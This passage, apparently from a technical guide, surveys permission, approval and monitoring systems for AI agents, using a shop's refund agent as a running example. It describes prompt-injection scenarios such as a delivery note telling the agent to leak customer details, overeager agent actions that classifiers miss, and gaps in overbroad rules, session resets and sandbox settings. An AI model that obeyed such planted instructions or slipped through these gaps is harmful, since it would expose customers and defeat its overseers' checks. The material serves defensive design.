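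If GitLab's governance service has a persistent error and cannot look up the rules, the agent gets no tools, which is the opposite of what happens when a rule is missing. A project's rules can tighten those of the group it belongs to but cannot loosen them.

### Command prefixes in Codex

Rules for a shell are harder to write because the whole request is a line of text. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses *prefix rules*, which compare the first words of a command with a pattern. One example in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display proposed code changes. Another allows `kubectl` followed by `get`, `describe` or `logs`, which inspect services running on a cluster of machines. The first rule does not allow `gh pr merge`, which would accept a change into the code, because `merge` is not in the pattern.

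A prefix rule allows any arguments after the prefix. `kubectl get` can display any kind of object that the user's credentials give access to, and on many clusters this includes stored passwords. A rule meant for debugging may therefore expose secrets, even though the command changes nothing. To prevent this, a team can name the permitted kinds of object in the pattern and give the agent credentials that don't allow access to the others.

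A command's text also leaves out much of what determines its effect. The same `kubectl` command might reach a test system or the live one, depending on settings stored elsewhere. As with the approved script in Claude Code, the rule covers only the command's text, not what the program does afterward.

Prefix rules are even less reliable for blocking commands, because different programs can have the same effect. A rule that blocks one deletion command does not stop a script from deleting the same files. Prefix rules are therefore best used to list permitted commands, with operating-system limits restricting everything else. OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox with restricted network access, but commands that its prefix rules allow run outside that sandbox without approval. A prefix that is too broad therefore lets unintended commands bypass both the sandbox and the approval step.

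### Checks that raise task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests whether strict rules make an agent less useful. It uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes bookings for simulated customers. The agent's instructions include the airline's policy, but the tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

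The researchers added four checks, each a short program that reads the proposed call and the current database before anything changes. They block wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, cancellations that the fare rules do not allow, and edits to records the agent has not read. When a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated chance of succeeding five times in a row rose even more, from 8% to 26%.

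The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other tasks was small enough to be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them did so at most once in 16, because the check uses the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

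The checks varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42 cases. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 12-point gain in success to the cancellation check. When they removed it from a set of five checks, success fell by 2 points, and when they removed any of the others, success rose by 3 to 6 points. This shows that the cancellation check was the most useful, but a 2-point drop is too small to account for the 12-point gain.

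Other reasons for caution are that the researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks and did not try repeating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. Some of the gain may also come from the explanations the agent received. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran that experiment only once, and the low end of the margin of error for the gain is almost zero. If a check crashed, their software let the tool call proceed, which would be a poor choice for payments.

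The checks did not help in the benchmark's retail part, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls. Reddy and colleagues conclude that developers should skip redundant checks there or build the policy into the tool. For the refund agent, this is another reason to have the refund server check who owns an order. A second check at the gateway may not raise task success, but it protects the shop if the server has a bug.

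### Permissions for a single task

An AI agent with a standing permission to issue refunds has that permission even when a customer only asks where her parcel is. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets permissions for each task instead. It treats the user's original request as trustworthy and permits only the tools and resources that the request needs. It would not permit refunds for the parcel question, so an instruction hidden in a delivery note could not trigger one.

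Writing such rules by hand for every kind of task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the tools' descriptions, records of normal tasks and examples of successful attacks. A program called a solver then searches for cases where the draft would break a fixed safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the draft. Once no such case remains, an administrator reviews the rules, which do not change while the agent works.

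During a task, a language model still answers narrow questions that the rules depend on, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted email. Ordinary software then applies the rules to the answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the solver's result as a guarantee that the rules contain no exploitable loopholes, but the guarantee covers only the requirements someone wrote down and assumes that the model's answers are correct. If the model wrongly labels an address from an email as coming from the user, the verified rules can allow the wrong action.

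The researchers tested ActGov with four models on two benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in tool results. On AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources, attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of cases without a defense and in at most 0.7% with ActGov. On AgentDojo, a more structured benchmark, no attack succeeded with ActGov.

ActGov's effect on task completion depended on the model. On AgentDyn without attacks, Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7% of tasks with or without ActGov, but DeepSeek-v4-pro dropped from 76.7% to 60.0% with ActGov. ActGov completed far more AgentDyn tasks than the four other defenses, though two of those completed none, which makes them weak comparisons. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, Progent completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 75.5% for ActGov, and let through 0.8% of attacks.

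Human review also seems to matter. In the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. When DeepSeek-v4-pro drafted the rules over five rounds, with half the training data and no human review, the same agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks. With rules from two other models, it completed about 30%. These tests changed several things at once, so they do not show how much of the loss came from removing the reviewers.

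The rules also transferred badly to unfamiliar work. With rules derived from AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of AgentDyn tasks, although no attack succeeded. Derived rules could work well for an agent that handles the same few kinds of customer request every day, but an agent with open-ended work would meet constant refusals until someone extended the rules.

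## Calls that need a person or an automatic reviewer

So far, every call by the refund agent has been allowed or denied. But a rule that checks only the amount and order number can't determine whether a $120 refund for a broken coffee machine is fair. The harness can instead hold the call and continue only if a reviewer, either a person or a second language model, approves it.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness with this third outcome and define its permission decision as a function:

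D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the session and P the policy. Each rule has conditions on the tool name, the arguments and the state, and applies only if all three hold. If the outcome is PROMPT, the harness requests confirmation from the application it runs in. If the request is denied, the tool does not run and the model receives a cancellation message.

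Agentao first denies operations that are always unsafe, changes attempted in read-only mode, and anything forbidden for the current run. It then applies the first matching rule, so rule order matters, unlike in Cedar. If no rule matches, it prompts for tools marked as needing confirmation and allows the rest. Jin and colleagues say that ambiguous cases fail closed, but a new tool that has no matching rule and isn't marked for confirmation would run without a prompt. A team that copies this design should deny such tools by default.

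### What a 93% approval rate shows

At launch, Claude Code prompted users for approval before every file change, shell command and network connection. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of prompts and described *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox that lets commands run freely within fixed limits cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

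A high approval rate can come from careful users as well as careless ones. If 1 prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of prompts, and someone who approves them all without reading approves 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure how often people approve requests known to be dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

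This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts.

People from outside the software industry did better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the requests for those seven. A second group saw prompts only for 10 actions that a model had flagged, including all seven, and approved 46% of the requests for the seven, so fewer prompts did not make people more careful,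 at least in a session this short.

A third group first wrote its own rules, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions when prompted. Of those asked to approve buying a $25 airport lounge pass they hadn't requested, 61% did. Yan kept recruiting for this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat. The result still shows that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and that the person may then decide badly.

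### What a reviewer needs to see

In 31 of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoice rows.

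| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests.

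For the coffee machine, the prompt should therefore show the order, the customer's complaint, any photo, the amount and the card that will receive the money. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests showing whether the action can be undone.

### Automatic review in Claude Code

In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of these decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

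Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can, without review, read and search files and edit those inside the project, where the user can inspect the changes through version control. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine. The user's own permission rules apply first, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a blanket permission for Python.

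The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's text so that the agent cannot argue for an action, and removes tool results because prompt injections usually arrive there. But this means the classifier cannot tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a search or invented it.

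The classifier may approve a risky action if the user specifically authorized it. A vague request such as "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of branches. Auto mode blocks some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks for them.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user to ask, it shuts down.

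The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking, and the second reasons through whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second reduced this to the 0.4% mentioned earlier, but also let more overeager actions through.

The full process lets through about 17 of every 100 overeager actions, compared with 6.6 for the first stage alone. The estimate of 17 is rough because it is based on only 52 real actions, from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The process missed about nine of the 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 30 per 100. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as enough.

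Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier can block more harmless actions than overeager ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions were overeager, it would stop about eight of those 10 and about 40 harmless actions.

The classifier's performance depends heavily on the test. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, far more than the testers did. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a harder test, in which the tasks placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded what was permitted, or 81%. Some actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among actions of the kind it reviews. This is a secondhand account of unusually ambiguous tasks, so it is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it suggests that the classifier is weakest where the user's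 permission is unclear.

### Automatic review in Codex

Codex's auto-review covers a narrower set of actions. The agent works in a sandbox, and a separate Codex agent mainly reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, as well as tool calls that would otherwise need a person's approval. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them. The reviewer should block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security settings or destroying data.

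According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. This access helps the reviewer trace where a value came from, but exposes it to text written by the agent or an attacker. Anthropic found that its own classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read such text.

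*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the review workload with 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so a person had to answer three questions instead of 720.

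The reviewer's catch rate is more useful for judging it than its 99% approval rate. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This doesn't show that it is better than Claude Code's classifier, whose 83% catch rate comes from real cases. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not consider it a security guarantee.

Trajectory Labs tested both products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only about 0.09% succeeded without it. Most of the difference between the products therefore came from the models, and the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode's review adds.

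### How long an approval lasts

Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Session-long approval saves time, but people may choose it without thinking. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully.

NVIDIA says "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control" for actions that break a sandbox's limits. Suppose a user lets the agent change a shell startup file for a legitimate reason. If the harness remembers that approval, an injected instruction could later add malicious code to the same file without triggering a prompt. NVIDIA recommends asking the user to confirm each such action, and setting company-wide prohibitions that no user can override.

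Asking people to approve the same harmless request every time makes fatigue worse. NVIDIA's scheme addresses this by permitting known operations in advance and prompting only for unexpected ones. If finance staff approve the same kind of refund 50 times a week, the shop should consider a narrow written permission for it.

An approval should also cover only the call that the reviewer saw. When a Codex user overrides a denial, the approval applies to one retry of exactly that action, and the retry is still reviewed. The shop can do the same by storing the approved order number, amount and card, comparing them with the call just before payment, and deleting the approval once the refund goes through. If the agent changes the amount from $120 to $420, it needs a new approval.

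### Choosing the reviewer

A person is the best reviewer when they understand the action and have time to check it. Anthropic argues that developers can usually judge a shell command but that office workers shouldn't have to. It recommends that an administrator set a fixed boundary for users who lack the expertise to judge exceptions.

In the refund agent's case, the customer should not approve the refund, because she benefits from it. She can confirm which item broke, but finance staff should decide, because they know what a normal claim looks like.

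Automatic review suits large numbers of actions that no person would read carefully. Auto mode and auto-review both treat the user's instructions as a source of authority, which makes sense for a developer working on her own code. But the shop's user may be a fraudster asking for money, so its reviewer would have to check each call against the shop's policy. The error rates measured on coding tasks would not apply to that reviewer.

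Fixed denial is the right choice when neither a person nor an automatic reviewer is reliable. It sometimes blocks a legitimate request, but staff can still handle it themselves. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though auto mode is its default.

### Allow, ask or deny for the refund agent

The shop can sort its calls with three rules, applied in this order:

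1. Deny a call if no permission covers it, or if a mistake would be hard to undo and either too expensive to risk or beyond the available reviewer's ability to judge.
2. Allow it if a fixed rule can settle the matter, or if a mistake would be cheap or easy to undo.
3. Otherwise, ask a reviewer who has the relevant evidence, and treat no answer as a refusal.

Whether to allow a refund automatically or ask a reviewer first depends on the amount. Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *a* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the share of requests that are undeserved, *r* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, *a* is the amount and *c* is the cost of one review. If 4% of requests are undeserved, staff catch half of them and a review costs $1, the break-even amount is $50. If staff caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the break-even amount would be about $184. The formula leaves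 out the cost of delays and of wrongly refused refunds, which both raise the threshold.

With the $50 threshold and an upper limit of $500, the calls come out as follows:

| Call | If it is a mistake | Who can judge it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | nothing to undo | fixed rule | allow |
| Refund up to $50 to the original card | hard to recover, but small | fixed rule | allow |
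| Refund above $50 and up to $500 to the original card | hard to recover | finance staff with the order and photos | ask |
| Refund above $500 | too expensive to risk on one click | finance staff, after a full review | deny, and staff handle it themselves |
| Refund to another card or account | hard to recover | nobody in the conversation can verify the account | deny |
| Email to the customer on the order | cannot be recalled | automatic reviewer, because there are many | ask, with doubtful cases going to staff |
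| Email to any other address | cannot be recalled | fixed rule | deny |

The catch rate *r* is the hardest of these numbers to find. The shop could estimate it much as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing staff refund requests it knows are undeserved, with the payment disconnected, and measuring the share they refuse.

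## Rules about sequences of calls and where data came from

The shop's rules so far allow emails only to the customer on the order. Suppose the shop also wants the agent to report faulty goods to their makers. The current rule becomes impractical, and because the shop buys from hundreds of small firms, it changes the email permission to accept any address. A policy engine that checks each call on its own will then let the agent look up an order and send an email, even when the email contains the customer's name and home address. Microsoft's Slack example had the same problem.

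A *stateful* rule can prevent this by checking what the agent did earlier, such as reading a customer record. A *data-origin* rule instead checks where each value in the email came from and who may receive it.

### Adding history to Cedar

Cedar gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before it. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's past actions. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, so the shop could keep the ones it has.

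According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for each call: a *request* when it authorizes the call, a *response* when the tool returns successfully, and an *error* when a rule denies the call or the tool fails. A `temporal` condition searches these events within a time window. It can look for one earlier event, check that something has stayed true since an event, count events, or add up their amounts.

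With the identifiers shortened, a rule for the shop's emails could be:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource == Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"look_up_order"::request{
    eventResource: resource
  }
}
unless {
  principal.hasTag("email") &&
  context.input.to == principal.getTag("email")
};
```

Once the agent has requested an order record, this rule blocks its emails for 24 hours, except those to the address in the customer's login token. The rule checks for the request rather than the response because AgentCore records the response shortly after the call completes, and an email sent before then might get through. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, 24 hours is the longest window a condition can have. In a longer conversation, the block would end while the model's input still contained the record.

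Dogwood can also require a matching approval before a payment. In one AWS example, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour. For the $120 coffee machine refund, the shop could require an approval from finance with the same order number and amount.

### Simultaneous calls and new sessions

Agents often send several calls at once, which can defeat a rule that works when calls arrive one by one. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of a $5,000 cap and three simultaneous transfers of $2,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because no transfer has finished and there are no responses to count. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, so the total reaches $2,000, $4,000 and then $6,000, and the rule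 denies the third transfer.

Matching requests fails for some rules because the history includes the request under review. A rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last transfer *request* would match its own request and block every transfer. AWS therefore matches responses in that rule and in its rule for approvals that work only once. But two refunds sent together could then both pass on one approval, since neither has finished when the engine checks the other. The refund server should prevent this by marking the approval as used in the same database transaction that authorizes the payment.

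AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session ID. AWS warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session, so a per-session limit will not stop a determined caller. If the shop's harness opens a new session for each chat, a limit of three refunds per session allows three more in the next chat. A per-customer limit belongs in the refund server, which has a record of every payment.

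Adding or changing a temporal rule ends the open sessions, and each new session starts with an empty history. If the harness carries the old conversation into a new session, the model still has the customer's address but the new history doesn't include the lookup, so the email rule does not apply. The harness should discard the conversation when the session ends.

InfoQ lists other drawbacks of keeping history. Evaluation can take longer as the event log grows, and the log holds sensitive data that someone must protect and eventually delete. Temporal conditions also rule out the mathematical analysis that AWS offers for Cedar, so a team must rely more on testing. AWS's Greenlight service, in preview since December 2026, could help with that testing. Before a team accepts a proposed rule, Greenlight shows which recorded calls the rule would block, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight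 uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

### One history for a whole sandbox

A gateway's history doesn't include what happens inside a shell. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that AWS released in October 2026, extends Dogwood's rules to cover this activity. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes four checkpoints: an interpreter for shell commands, another for Python code, a broker for tool servers and a gateway for network traffic. The macOS kernel blocks the other routes out of the sandbox. All four checkpoints use the same Dogwood engine to decide what to allow, and the engine denies by default.

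All four checkpoints write to one event history, so a rule can connect actions that pass through different checkpoints. For example, a rule can block outbound web requests after the agent reads a file from a customer-data directory, even if a shell command reads the file and a Python script attempts the request ten minutes later. With separate histories, the network gateway would have no record of the read and would allow the request.

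In AWS's demonstration, an agent that responds to technical incidents may post to Slack at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth post fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait and try again.

A user can give the agent direct access to files by listing them in a settings file called `box.toml`. The operating system still confines the agent to those files, but reads and writes to them bypass the policy engine and are missing from the shared history. If someone lists the customer-data directory there, the rule against outbound requests will never apply. Taking the directory off the list fixes this, because the agent can then reach it only through the interpreters.

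Strands Box also relies on a lot of code being correct. Anderson wanted a checking mechanism small enough to analyze completely, but Strands Box's includes two interpreters and software that intercepts network protocols. Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who wrote about its design, acknowledges that "bugs could mean bypassed policy." AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it with techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. Such testing reduces the risk but doesn't show that the checks always hold. The sandbox is still a developer preview and runs only on Macs with Apple chips.

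### What goes wrong without rules on combinations

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how much protection depends on rules about combined effects. Their system first collects facts about each tool, such as which data it reads and whether it contacts outside services. These facts come from the tool's description, its system calls, trial runs against mock services and its source code. The rules form a logic program, which a solver applies to the facts to derive conclusions.

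One of their examples resembles the shop's problem. One tool can read database records, and another can update a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. ToolGuardian admits both tools, and each call is acceptable for its task. But if a sensitive read comes before an external update in the same workflow, a rule blocks the workflow unless the policy makes an exception for that transfer.

The test had 20 prepared scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. ToolGuardian classified all 20 correctly, as did a version in ordinary program code and one in which a language model applied the rules. When the researchers removed the combination rules from the program-code version, it still classified every single-call scenario correctly but allowed four unsafe workflows among the eight multi-step scenarios.

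Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so they treat the perfect score only as evidence that the software matches its specification. The drop without combination rules is more informative, though it is based on four cases. The test involved classifying prepared scenarios, so it did not measure the attack success rate or the number of completed tasks.

ToolGuardian's rule considers the order of the two actions. It would block the GitHub update even if the update contained nothing from the database.

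### Labels on values

The shop's email rule is just as imprecise, because the agent must look up the order to find out which kettle broke and then cannot email the maker. A rule based on where the data came from can allow the fault report and still stop the leak.

Dogwood allows a simple version of this. An AWS example permits a transfer only to an account number that an earlier lookup returned, which keeps the agent from inventing one. But a match shows only that the number appeared in a result, and someone may have planted it there.

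A fuller approach attaches a *label* to each value. Denning set out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues applied it to agents in CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025), as did Costa, Köpf and colleagues in FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2026).

For the shop, a label could record a value's sources, *S*, and the parties who may receive it, *R*:

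| Value | Source | May go to |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and address | order record | customer, shop |
| Product code K-20 | shop's catalogue | anyone |
| Delivery note | text typed by a customer | customer, shop |
| Maker's email address | shop's catalogue | anyone |

When a computation combines values *x* and *y* into *z*, the labels combine too:

S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y)  and  R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

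A result that combines several pieces of data keeps the sources of all of them, and only a party allowed to receive every piece may receive the result. For example, a sentence containing the product code can go to anyone, but if the customer's name is added, only the customer and the shop may receive it.

The check runs when the agent tries to send something. The shop would allow an email if the recipient may receive everything in the body and the recipient's address came from a trusted source. The first condition protects the customer's details, and the second prevents an injected instruction from determining where the email goes.

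Labels are hard to track through a language model because any word it writes might depend on any record in its input. CaMeL addresses this with two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other extracts values from untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks them before each call. An injected instruction can corrupt an extracted value but cannot add a call to the program.

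FIDES lets a single model choose each step as results arrive. It can store a tool's result in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents, so the result's label does not carry over to later output.

### Four calls under three kinds of rule

Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in the delivery note of order 4417. It tells the agent to send the customer's details to an address in the note. The agent makes four calls:

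| Call | Per-call rules | Stateful rule | Data-origin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order 4417 | allow | allow | allow |
| 2. Look up the maker of K-20 | allow | allow | allow |
| 3. Email the maker that a K-20 arrived cracked | allow | deny | allow |
| 4. Email the customer's name and address to the address in the note | allow | deny | deny |

The per-call rules never stop the leak, because the email permission accepts any address. The stateful rule blocks the fault report at call 3, then the leak at call 4. The data-origin rule blocks only call 4, for two reasons. The stranger is not allowed to receive the customer's details, and the address came from the delivery note.

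Call 3 passes the data-origin rule only if each field has its own label and the email's text depends only on the product code. A program that inserts that code into a fixed sentence meets the second condition. If the model reads the whole order and then writes the email freely, the text carries every label in the order, and the rule denies call 3 too.

### Argument provenance in AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tracks origin only for the arguments that matter most. Before each call, AgentCap's policy engine checks several conditions, such as that the agent has completed the required earlier steps and does not already hold a permission that must not be combined with the new one. If all the conditions are met, the engine issues a short-lived signed token. In the paper's banking policy, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer.

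The policy also marks some arguments as *bound*, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap records where each value came from and rejects a bound argument if only untrusted content supports it. If the user wrote the same account number in the request, the payment can go ahead.

The researchers treat the user's task as trusted, which would be a mistake for the shop. A fraudster could type her own card number into the chat, and the check would treat that as a valid source for the refund's card number. The shop should accept that number only from its record of the original payment.

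The evaluation used all of AgentDojo (97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones) and 1,054 attacked cases from InjecAgent, another benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The researchers also built 51 InjecAgent cases without attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with | Completion lost when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
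| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The reduction in attacks is large and appears in all four comparisons. The losses without attacks are less certain because each is only three to seven tasks and every figure comes from a single run.

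Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o targeted the agent's reply, which checks on tool calls don't cover. Others changed an argument that the policy had not bound, or arrived through a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted. These last two are policy errors, which the policy's author can fix by binding the argument or labeling the field.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8. Each denial or abnormal result multiplies the score by 0.7, so the first three lower it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. With the default settings, the agent loses permission to change anything after the second denial or abnormal result and goes into a sandbox after the third. Normal results raise the score very slowly. This contains an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but if all the shop's chats shared one agent identity, three planted delivery notes could shut down refunds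 for everyone.

### Do labels spread until nothing works?

The usual objection to data-origin rules is that labels only accumulate. After an agent reads a customer's message, an order and a few emails, everything it writes soon carries a label that blocks sending, as happens on a small scale in call 3.

CaMeL is a fairly direct test of the objection that labels would paralyze an agent, because it carries them through the whole program. It completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses, which is a noticeable loss but far from paralysis.

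AgentCap's losses are similar in size but are weaker evidence on this point. It checks the sources of selected arguments and does not label everything the model writes, so labels have little chance to spread. Its policies also had an advantage that a shop's would not, because the researchers wrote them by hand from the tools and the descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks, and a shop can't read its customers' requests in advance. The researchers did fix the policies before running the tests. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.35% of the tasks when there were no attacks and Progent completed 68.04%, but a language model generated Progent's rules during the run.

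The objection is strongest when the task depends on outside content. If a manager asks an agent to pay the invoice attached to an email, the account number may appear only in that invoice. If the policy treats the invoice as untrusted, AgentCap would block the payment whether the invoice is genuine or forged. This probably happens more often in open-ended work than in AgentDojo's fairly structured tasks.

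Several remedies limit the spread of labels, and some give up part of the protection. Labeling fields separately takes only the effort of writing the labels, and hiding results in variables works when the model doesn't need to read them. Toyoda and colleagues also mention RTBAS, which screens for the earlier data an action depends on, and APPA, which adds ways to recover. If a screener misses a dependency, it drops a label that should have stayed, and the customer's address could leak.

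The shop can also release information deliberately, as ToolGuardian's exceptions do. A fixed function could add up a week of refunds and give the total a less restrictive label. Someone has to judge that the total reveals nothing important, because if the week had only one refund, the total would be that customer's refund. For the invoice, the payment tool could take the account number from the company's own supplier records, or a person could confirm a new one by telephone.

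For fault reports, the shop can avoid free text. It could add a tool, `report_fault`, that accepts an order number and one of ten listed faults. The tool server would look up the maker's address and insert the product code into a fixed message. The agent would then have no reason to email outsiders, and the shop could restore its original rule that denies every address except the customer's.

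## Restricting what an agent can reach over the network

The shop's agent can no longer email outsiders through a tool, but if it had the shell the finance team wanted, it could run a program that opens its own connection. A network limit restricts where such a program can connect.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs limits on both network and file access. Without a network limit, a manipulated agent could send out any file it can read. Without a file limit, it could regain network access by altering the system's own files.

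### One exit through a proxy

The usual design removes all network access and then adds back a single route to a *proxy*, a program that makes requests on behalf of other programs.

Anthropic describes how to do this with a *container*, a group of programs with its own view of files, processes and network. The container has no network interface, so programs inside it cannot connect directly to other machines. They can communicate with the outside only through a *Unix socket*, a special file that two programs on the same machine use to exchange data. The proxy listens at the other end, outside the container, where the agent's programs cannot stop it or edit its list. On a cloud service, a firewall can do the same by blocking all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

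Setting the environment variables that tell programs to use a proxy is not enough. Most command-line tools follow these variables, but some programs ignore them and connect directly. Removing the direct route makes those programs fail instead.

The container also must not have other sockets that connect outside it. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that access to the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively gives access to the host machine.

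When a request arrives, the proxy compares its hostname with the allowlist and refuses anything that is not on it. Small differences in a pattern change what it matches. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives these rules for Codex:

| Pattern | Matches `example.com` | Matches `api.example.com` |
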